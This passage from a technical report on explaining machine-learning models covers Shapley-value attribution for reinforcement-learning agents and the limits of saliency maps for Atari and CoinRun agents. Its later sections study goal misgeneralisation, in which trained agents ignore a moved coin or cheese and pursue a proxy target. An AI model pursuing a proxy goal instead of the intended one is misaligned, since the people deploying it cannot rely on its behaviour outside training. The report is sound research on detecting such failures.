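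They report that the contrastive networks' maps tended to be more faithful and smaller, and to change less when the image changed slightly. Agreement with human outlines of the objects showed no clear pattern. The maps also differed less from class to class. This matters because a map that always marked the main object, whatever class the user asked about, would be stable and fairly compact but would do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

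The results do not carry over directly to the embeddings from CLIP or SimCLR, because the explained quantity is different. A contrastive network has no class scores, so Arrighi and colleagues replaced its last part, to which they had applied the contrastive training, with a linear classifier trained on the embedding underneath. Grad-CAM then explains that classifier's score for one class. With a linear classifier on averaged features, the map shows where units weighted towards that class are active. A unit that responds to printed text could make thousands of images similar and still be missing from the map if the classifier gives it no weight. BiLRP could show the unit's effect on similarity without a classifier, but someone would still have to judge whether the text mattered for the intended use.

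## What is there to explain in an agent that learns by acting?

An agent's actions change what it observes later. A feature can therefore affect what the agent does, how well it then performs, or only someone's prediction of how well it will perform. An explanation of one of these can be misleading about the others.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s$, which here is a list of feature values. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return from step $t$ is

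$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two functions give the expected return:

$$V^\pi(s) = E_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s, a) = E_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The first is the value function. The second assumes that the agent takes action $a$ now, regardless of the policy, and follows the policy afterwards. Agents rarely know either function exactly, so they learn estimates. We write $\hat V$ for an estimate of $V^\pi$.

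Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that navigates by road signs. Each sign gives two features, a direction and a distance. The car starts at a sign reading "right, 10 miles" and turns right. It comes to a second sign, "left, 2 miles", turns left and arrives. Each action has a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10, so the undiscounted return is 10 − 2 = 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. (With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the first sign would be −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1.) Turning left at the first sign would also take the car to the destination, by another route of the same length. Turning right at the second sign would take it off the map and end the trip with a return of −1.

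### Three games with the same players

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain in their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a particular action, an outcome is the return it goes on to achieve, and a prediction is an estimate of that return by the agent or an observer.

Each of these becomes a separate Shapley game among the features. The games differ in their characteristic function $v(C)$, the explained quantity when the agent or observer can see only the features in a set $C$. Let $d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s'$, counting only states that match the visible features of $s$. This is the conditional way of hiding a feature, with the agent's own experience as the dataset. The characteristic functions for behaviour and predictions are averages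 over the matching states:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \sum_{s'} d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s'), \qquad v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \sum_{s'} d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V(s')$$

The one for outcomes is the return of a handicapped agent:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = E_{\mu_C}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The policy $\mu_C$ uses the averaged action probabilities from the behaviour game whenever the agent is in state $s$, and the original policy $\pi$ everywhere else. The outcome game therefore measures what happens when the agent acts on incomplete information. In the prediction game, only the forecaster loses information, while the agent still sees everything.

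For actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, the behaviour game uses the average action instead of a probability.

### What the first road sign contributes

The car spends half of its decisions at each sign. With neither feature visible, it therefore turns right with probability 0.5. Seeing either the arrow or the distance is enough to tell which sign it is at. This gives the following values for the first sign, "right, 10 miles":

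| Explained quantity | Neither visible | Direction only | Distance only | Both visible | Score for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Return achieved | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |

In the first row, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. The sign explains why the car turns right instead of acting as it does on average.

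In the second row, the return is 8 whatever the car sees, because both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return.

In the third row, a forecaster who knows nothing about the car's position predicts the average of 8 and 9. Learning either feature reveals that the car is at the first sign and lowers the forecast by 0.5, and the two features share this reduction. The direction gets a negative score even though the car follows it correctly, because in this city a right arrow happens to mean the destination is still far away.

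The second sign, "left, 2 miles", does matter to the outcome. With neither feature visible, the car turns left half the time, for a return of 9, and otherwise drives off the map, for a return of −1, so the average return is 4. Either feature alone restores the return to 9, so each gets an outcome score of +2.5. Their prediction scores are only +0.25 each, because the forecast rises only from 8.5 to 9.

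A clue can even have a positive outcome score and a negative prediction score. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess has a reward of −1. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue improves the agent's next guess and the return it achieves, so its outcome score is positive. Its prediction score is negative because the agent's expected return is −0.5 with two codes left. If no letter had been in the right place, the code could only have been BB, and the expected return would have been 0.

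### Why a value function does not explain performance

Before SVERL, several teams applied the shap library to the value functions of agents that controlled traffic lights or responded to emergencies in power grids. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives two examples in which the resulting scores do not explain the agent's performance.

In the first, an agent plays noughts and crosses as crosses, perfectly and against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for losing and 0 for a draw. The agent cannot win and never loses, so every state it reaches is worth 0. Suppose the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent has to block the third square. A forecaster would predict 0 whichever squares were visible, because every average of zeros is 0. All nine squares therefore get a prediction score of 0.

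The agent does need to see those two noughts. Suppose that with them hidden it would choose the blocking square only three times in ten. It would lose the other seven games, and its expected return would drop from 0 to −0.7. The two noughts therefore get the highest scores on the board in the outcome game. Someone who took the prediction scores to measure performance would wrongly conclude that the agent could play just as well without seeing them.

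The other example is a grid in which the best move is always north. Squares in the lower row are two moves from the goal and worth 8, and squares in the upper row are worth 9. A forecaster who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row number gets a score of −0.5. But the outcome scores are zero, because the agent goes north in every square and would achieve the same return without seeing its coordinates.

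The two kinds of score agree in some tasks. Beechey and colleagues describe a dice game in which the agent may roll either die again and wins if the final total is at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and rolls everything else again. In every state, a die has a negative prediction score exactly when this policy rolls it again. But the definition of a prediction score doesn't guarantee such a match, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a task is more like the dice game or noughts and crosses.

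### How would the agent act without a feature?

A policy gives probabilities only for complete states, so hiding a feature requires an assumption about what the agent would do without it. Beechey and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption with two versions of the car. Agent A follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can work out the turn from either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random only if it sees neither. When the sign is complete, both agents always make the same turn.

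| Agent | Score for turning right at the first sign (direction, distance) | Score for return at the second sign (direction, distance) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| B | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Both rows satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. Beechey and colleagues describe SVERL's explanations as uniquely determined by the axioms, which is true once someone has chosen a characteristic function. But the axioms don't determine whether to choose Agent A's function or Agent B's. SVERL's averaging rule always gives B's scores in this example, even if the car's program reads only the arrow.

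They justify the averaging rule on the grounds that, of all policies that use only the visible features, it produces the one whose action probabilities are closest to the original ones in mean squared error. This criterion is sensible, but it is an additional assumption, and another criterion can change the scores.

An agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares on the bottom row of a grid. From the left square it must go east to the right square, then north three times to the goal. In the right square, an agent that sees neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, its overall rate of going north. Otherwise it tries to go east, hits a wall, loses a point and tries again. Its expected return is 6.83, compared with 7 for the normal agent. An agent that sees only its row can't tell which starting square it is in, so it goes north with probability 2/3 and its expected return is 6.5.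 An agent that sees only its column still gets the full 7. The outcome scores are therefore about +0.33 for the column and −0.17 for the row, so knowing the row apparently lowers the return.

Now suppose that an agent with missing information always takes the likeliest action instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It would go north in all of these cases and get 7 every time. Both scores would be zero, and the harm from knowing the row would disappear. (In the left square, the same rule would make an agent that sees neither coordinate push north against a wall for ever, so it isn't a good general replacement.)

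Beechey and colleagues also consider retraining the agent on fewer features, or replacing a missing feature with a special symbol. They reject retraining because the new agent solves a different problem and may not learn a stable policy. They reject the symbol because an agent that never trained with it won't necessarily treat it as missing information. Both objections are reasonable if the purpose is to explain an existing agent, but they depend on that purpose, and none of the axioms implies them.

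The outcome scores above are computed by hiding the feature only in the state being explained. The 2023 paper also defines a version that hides it in every state, which suits someone deciding whether to remove a sensor. The two versions differ greatly at the first road sign. A car that can't see that one sign always arrives, but a car that can't see any signs and happens to turn right there has an even chance of driving off the map at the next junction.

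### Scores depend on where the agent goes

SVERL averages over the states that the agent visits under its own policy. Suppose that half of the car's trips now start at the second sign. The roads, signs and policy are unchanged, but the car now makes only a third of its decisions at the first sign. A car that sees nothing therefore turns right with probability 1/3, so at the first sign each feature's score for turning right increases from 0.25 to 0.33. At the second sign, a car that sees nothing now turns the correct way more often, so its expected return rises from 4 to 5.67 and each feature's outcome score falls from 2.5 to 1.67. A developer who compared the scores before and after this change might think the car had learned to use its signs differently.

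A more serious problem arises when the new environment combines features in ways the agent has never encountered. For example, one car might follow the arrow while another ignores it, turning right whenever the distance is 10 miles and left whenever it is 2. In the original city, both cars make the same turn at every sign, so SVERL gives both features 0.25 for both cars. At a sign in a second city that reads "left, 10 miles", the first car turns left, but the second turns right and may never arrive. The scores from the original city don't reveal this difference.

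Hiding features marginally would distinguish the two cars, because it also tests them on "left, 10 miles". All the credit then goes to the arrow for the first car and to the distance for the second. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version, partly for the usual reason that the marginal one relies on impossible inputs. But a state that cannot occur in one city may be common in the next. To find out how a car will perform after a move, it is better to test it directly on the new combinations, since even the marginal scores average over them.

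Outcome scores also depend on how the agent would behave in unfamiliar states. The score of zero at the first sign holds only if a car that turned left would still find its way. A car that has only practised the right-hand route might drive off the map at the next junction on the left, for a return of −2. If it saw neither feature at the first sign, its expected return would then be the average of 8 and −2, which is 3, and the two features would get 2.5 each instead of zero. On every normal trip, this car follows the same route as one that could find its way after a left turn.

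Averaging a feature's behaviour scores over all the states an agent visits does not give a usable summary of its behaviour either, because Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is exactly zero for any policy. In the road-sign example, direction scores +0.25 for turning right at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Prediction scores also average to zero, because both kinds of score measure departures from the agent's own average. Outcome scores can have a non-zero average, which for direction in this example is (0 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25. To summarise behaviour, an analyst would have to average the scores' absolute values or choose a different set of states.

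### What exact scores cost, and how close the approximations come

The computation for one explanation grows in proportion to $2^n \times |\mathcal S|$, where $n$ is the number of features and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Beechey and colleagues' largest example, Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which gives 65,536 sets of features and up to 11 billion terms. Outcomes are even harder to explain, because each set of features defines a slightly different policy, and the explanation requires calculating each policy's return or estimating it by playing. For Minesweeper, they estimated the returns from simulated games.

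In late 2025, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. For behaviour it has two stages:

1. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It can't distinguish states that look the same once masked, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the value that the behaviour game needs.
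2. A second network receives the complete state and outputs a score for every feature. It learns by a regression with the same weights as KernelSHAP, using the first network's outputs.

For outcomes, a further network estimates the return of an agent that loses some features only in the state being explained.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour values, outcome values and outcome scores. This limit is fairly loose, because a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, and some of the scores in the road-sign example were only 0.25. Networks trained on another network's estimates were also less accurate than those trained on exact values, so errors accumulated.

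They then trained the two behaviour networks on much larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features. The largest has at least 280 billion states, so an exact explanation could take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ terms. The first network took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates to train and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. This is good evidence that the method remains practical to train on large games. Its accuracy on them is largely untested, because nobody can compute the true scores for comparison. A low training loss for the second network shows only that it fits the first network's estimates, including any errors in them.

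An agent that is still learning is also difficult to explain, because the correct scores change with its policy. When the explanation networks received one or two updates per policy update, their errors rose sharply as the agent improved. With ten or more, the errors stayed fairly low. Networks trained on the agent's old experience were less accurate than those trained on new data from its final policy, even after a correction for how its behaviour had changed.

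Beechey and Şimşek also tried training the second network without the first. In place of each average over the states that match the visible features, they used the policy's output for one such state chosen at random. The noise averages out over many updates. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. But it requires a supply of matching states, which are likely to be scarce when an agent has dozens of features and visits most states no more than once.

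### Explanations that sound right

For the largest game, Beechey and Şimşek also examine one explanation by eye. The agent is looking for a four-letter code made from A, B and C. It has made four guesses and is about to try CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses get the highest scores, and the first, AACA, gets a neutral one. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because guesses two to four establish that the code has one B and three Cs, and they call the first guess redundant.

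But the first guess is needed to identify the code. The later three leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC. The feedback on AACA was one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place, so the third letter is C, which rules out CCBC. A neutral score for this guess could mean that the agent ignores the clue and picks between the two codes by luck, that its later guesses already reflect the clue, so the clue adds little once they are visible, or that the approximation missed the clue's effect. The score looked reasonable only because the accompanying account of the game seemed to make sense.

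A similar thing happened with the 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues. In one example, a taxi has to collect a passenger, and they reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed much more to performance than its $x$ coordinate. They explained that without knowing $y$, the taxi might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place, which has a large penalty. In 2025 they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two scores and that $x$ contributes more. They say the earlier discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the combinations of features that a Shapley value averages over. Because the mechanism they described was real, it could make the wrong ranking sound convincing.

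They advise treating such accounts as hypotheses. In Minesweeper, they found that some unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome scores. They suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it, and confirmed this by computing behaviour scores for opening those squares. This is a better check than intuition, although it uses the same assumptions about hidden features as the original scores. Changing the board and watching the agent play would be a more independent check.

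### Why this action instead of that one?

People often want to know why an agent chose one action over a particular alternative. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactual Shapley values, which divide the difference in expected return between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

$$\Delta Q(s, a^*, a) = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a)$$

Another version averages this difference over all the actions. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's score for the difference is its score for the best action minus its score for the alternative. In one of Shi and colleagues' grids, moving right is always best. At the starting corner, the two coordinates score 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next best, so their counterfactual scores are 0 and 2. Shi and colleagues conclude that the second coordinate, which changes when the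 agent moves right, matters more to the decision.

An agent that always moves right doesn't need either coordinate to decide, so the 2 can't mean that its choice depends on where it is. The 2 seems to come from their convention that a set with no features is worth zero. An agent trained in this grid without seeing its coordinates could still learn that right is the best move. Under the convention, that agent counts as having no preference, so the coordinates get credit for a preference it would have anyway.

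If we divide the same difference for the car using SVERL's way of hiding features, the result is surprising in a different way. At the first sign, turning right and turning left are both worth 8, so the difference is 0. At the second sign, turning right is worth 10 less than turning left. A forecaster who sees neither feature therefore expects right to be worse by 5 on average. At the first sign, seeing either feature raises this difference to 0, so each feature gets +2.5 in favour of turning right, even though right is no better than left there. The scores are correct, but they are positive only because turning right is worse than turning left at the second sign.

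Shi and colleagues train a new agent for each set of features instead of hiding features from an existing agent. Beechey and colleagues reject this approach. The scores therefore depend on several agents, and the number to train doubles with each added feature. A taxi with four features needs at most 16 agents, but a Minesweeper board with 16 squares would need 65,536. For Minesweeper, Shi and colleagues reduced the features to three by treating all the known squares as one feature.

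Shi and colleagues illustrate the method in five kinds of environment but do not measure its error or test its faithfulness, and some of the published scores are hard to reconcile with the definition. If a set with no features is worth zero, the scores should add up to the difference in value between the two actions, which cannot be negative when the first action is the best one. Yet in one taxi state, the four scores for the best action against the fifth-best are −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2, a total of −5.9. Shi and colleagues may have used a different baseline there, or the retrained agents may not have learned accurate values.

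## Do saliency maps show what an agent is trying to do?

The Shapley scores in the last section were for agents that receive a few named features, such as a direction and a distance. Many agents receive only the pixels of a video game, and researchers usually explain them with saliency maps. A saliency map describes how one output of the network responds to changes in one frame, but people who look at it often want to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

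### Four ways to make a map

Many game-playing agents are actor-critic networks, which have two outputs, and each output can have its own saliency map. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value function, and training uses this estimate to improve the actor.

The simplest method takes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each pixel, as for an image classifier. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and blurred small patches instead. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is largest at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

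$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch's score is

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\|^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of the actor's raw scores for the possible actions, before the network's last step turns them into probabilities. The critic's map instead uses the change in the critic's value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a patch at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 altered copies.

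Suppose an agent in the tennis-like game Pong has raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for moving up, staying and moving down. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1, the ball's saliency score is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring the scoreboard changes them to 3, 2 and 1, the scoreboard's saliency score is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. The map therefore highlights the scoreboard more than the ball, even though blurring the scoreboard doesn't affect what the agent does, because adding 1 to every raw score leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps. Squaring the changes in raw scores also removes their signs, so the map does not show which action became more likely.

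A third method, which Iyer and colleagues published in 2018, works on whole objects. It finds each object by comparing the screen with a stored picture, paints over the object in the background colour, and records how much the estimated values of the actions change. The fourth method draws the attention weights of networks with built-in attention layers, though, as with language models, a large weight need not mean a large effect.

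### Agents with the answers on the screen

The best evidence for these maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew what the maps should show. They trained agents to copy an expert agent's moves in three Atari games, and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely next move. For control agents, the row contained random values. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the hint agents from the controls by watching them play. The blur maps for the two groups differed clearly in all three games. This result is better than those for watermarks on photographs, where the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on it.

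They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. After the plain videos, 11 students (35.5%) chose the control agent. After the same videos with saliency maps, 18 (58.1%) did. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change may come from a second viewing, but the students' comments suggest that the maps were the reason.

In this test the shortcut was a bright row of dots with no other role in the game. The maps of ordinary agents are harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, usually with one shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was not robust and had learned a precise series of moves that works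 because the game is deterministic.

That may be true, but the agent also had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that had worked out the ball's path from earlier frames would hardly react to the ball being blurred in this one. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight would distinguish the two explanations.

A highlight on the opponent's paddle would be just as ambiguous. The agent might be aiming away from the opponent, which is good play. If the opponent always stays level with the ball, the agent might instead be using the opponent's paddle to find the ball, and would lose track of it against an opponent that moved differently. To find out which, one would have to move the paddle independently of the ball and watch what the agent did.

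### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Researchers rarely run such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the papers interpreted the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of what it had learned. They provided further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims.

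In one of the three, which used a submarine game, the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They ran the game several more times and found that suffocation was the main cause of death. The other two changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent did not eat it, which suggested that it had memorised the route. In Space Invaders, the researchers inverted the enemies' triangular formation, but the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

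Some of the other claims could not be tested. One paper says that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that no observation could show this to be false. They recommend that a claim specify the objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result.

### Changing the pixels and changing the game

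Blurring a brick produces an image that the game would never draw. The resulting score measures how much the network's output changes when that patch loses detail. The claim that "the agent aims at gaps in the wall" is about objects in the game, and it implies that the agent would still aim at a gap if the gap were somewhere else.

An agent that aims at any gap and one that recognises only a familiar arrangement of pixels near the left edge could have the same saliency map. We can tell which agent we have only by moving the gap, as with the exit in the earlier maze example.

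Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself using ToyBox, which provides versions of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object and let the game draw the screen. Any change must preserve the feature that the claim is about. For example, reflecting the whole scene keeps a gap intact. Moving the player, however, may change its distance from every enemy at once, which would make it hard to attribute any effect to one of them.

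The researchers tested three claims, using one agent for each of two games. The first game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks. The map highlighted the tunnel strongly, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The highlight weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position and cannot have been a response to tunnels in general.

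Atrey and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis that the agent aims at tunnels does not hold for all possible tunnels. But they measured how much the saliency map highlights a tunnel, which does not show whether the agent is aiming at it. A more direct test would be to move the tunnel and count how often the ball enters it.

### A highlighted scoreboard

Amidar, the second game, is similar to Pac-Man. The map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character, which was unexpected because the score is only a record of points already won. One possibility was that the agent used it as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways while the agent played, and compared 1,000 time steps with the original game. The table gives the correlation between the change in the agent's reward and the change in how strongly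 each kind of map highlighted the score:

| Displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the highlight followed nearly the same course as before. The largest correlation in the table accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The main text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, but three of the four p-values in the appendix are below 0.001. Neither is very informative, because the p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive moments of a game as independent. The correlations may also partly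 reflect the scoring procedure, which set the highlight to zero after the agent died and held its reward constant.

The map correctly identified the scoreboard as an input that affects the agent, since altering the scoreboard did affect the agent. But the map could not show which alterations would do harm, or why. Atrey and colleagues say that behaviour is "underdetermined" by saliency, meaning that the same map is compatible with quite different play.

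The last claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. In 1,000 frames, the object-masking map showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted. The correlation was weak or had the wrong sign for four of the five enemies, and was −0.275 for the fifth. The blur maps in the appendix gave a different result, which the paper doesn't discuss. They highlighted all five enemies more strongly at closer distances, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, so a viewer who saw that pattern in them would have been right.

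But when the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the relation disappeared for four of the five and shrank to −0.126 for the other. So closeness probably did not cause most of the highlighting, and something else that tends to happen when enemies are near may have caused it. As with the tunnel, these results do not show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, because the researchers did not measure that.

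### The coin and the end of the level

Even a saliency map that passed all these tests would show what the agent responds to, which can differ from what it pursues. The platform game CoinRun provides an example. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

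They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new setting but seems to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

The success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of its test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding lava and monsters. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have influenced the agent slightly.

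Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found them wherever they were.

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the maze example at the start of this report. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A map from training that highlighted the yellow line could have been perfectly faithful without revealing whether the colour or the shape mattered, because the same pixels show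 both.

### What attribution showed about a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is one of the most careful attribution studies of any agent, and it was done before anyone had moved the coin. The researchers trained a network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. They used Integrated Gradients to divide the critic's estimate among the units of a hidden layer, then grouped those units by what they responded to, such as coins, enemies or buzzsaws. As one would hope, coins usually got positive scores and enemies negative ones.

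They checked the hazards by intervention. They edited the network so that later layers no longer received the signal they had identified with buzzsaws, and did the same separately for enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by what killed the agent:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
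| Buzzsaw signal removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy signal removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

This is strong evidence that the signals did what the attribution suggested, but also evidence that the attribution was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network failed fewer levels because of buzzsaws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

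They did not report a similar edit for the coin, and the positive score for coins turned out to be a poor guide to the agent's goal. Members of Langosco's team later ran the published network in levels with the coin moved. It ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and continued to the end. (Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

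Hilton and colleagues had pointed out part of the difficulty, which is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and do equally well in training. Buzzsaws and enemies appear in many places, so the network had to recognise them separately from their surroundings, but it had no similar reason to separate the coin from the end of the level.

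The researchers suspect that features become interpretable only when training is varied enough. Networks trained on just 100 levels completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels and seemed to use irrelevant background objects to count down to the end. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because they judged interpretability by eye.

### The actor and the critic want different things

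The other difficulty is that the maps explained the critic, but the actor chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues studied both the actor and the critic. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin, at several stages of the level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They also made gradient maps of the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They say the maps alone show only that the wall seems more important, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. The signs of the gradients didn't help, because even buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be good for the agent. They settled whether the coin mattered by removing it from the image.

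The wall therefore looked like the agent's real target. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the states the critic valued most should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

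The previous section's distinction between explaining behaviour and explaining predicted return matters in practice here. A completely faithful saliency map of the critic would have highlighted the wall, and anyone who read it as a map of the agent's goal would have been wrong.

A different approach is to infer the goal from the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path through a 20 by 20 grid was goal-directed, meaning that the agent was heading for a particular square with occasional random moves. The alternative was that the agent followed a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths they generated to head for the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random.

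The calculation can also estimate which square the agent is heading for. But it needs a list of possible goals in advance, and the researchers say it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

As with classifiers, saliency maps can suggest what to test, and Atrey and colleagues recommend using them as an exploratory tool. For example, in their work on Amidar, a map gave them a reason to alter the score display to see whether the agent depended on it, a test few people would otherwise think of.

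Greydanus and colleagues had a similar experience with Ms. Pac-Man. Their agents played badly, and the maps showed little response to the ghosts. This led them to examine the rewards, and they noticed that there was no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. The natural next step would be to add one, retrain the agent and see whether it avoided ghosts.

Saliency maps can also help explain single mistakes. In Hilton and colleagues' agent, the critic's estimate of success once rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. Attribution traced the rise to a yellow-brown shape beside a wall in the background. The network had apparently mistaken the shape for a coin.

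A saliency map can only suggest goals that are visible on the screen. "Go right" is a rule about the agent's own movement, so the map need not highlight any object for it, and a person who looks for the goal among the highlighted objects will not find it. Saulières, reviewing papers published up to 2024, notes that methods for finding what change to the situation would change the agent's action are still under-represented.

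### Testing for causal confusion without a map

An agent is causally confused if it relies on a correlation between features that does not hold everywhere. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a medical system that learns to send patients with arm pain to emergency care, because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. The system then sends a patient with a minor arm injury there too. A feature that misleads an agent in one situation can still be useful in another, as arm pain is when deciding how to treat the arm.

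ReCCoVER searches for such cases before the agent goes into use:

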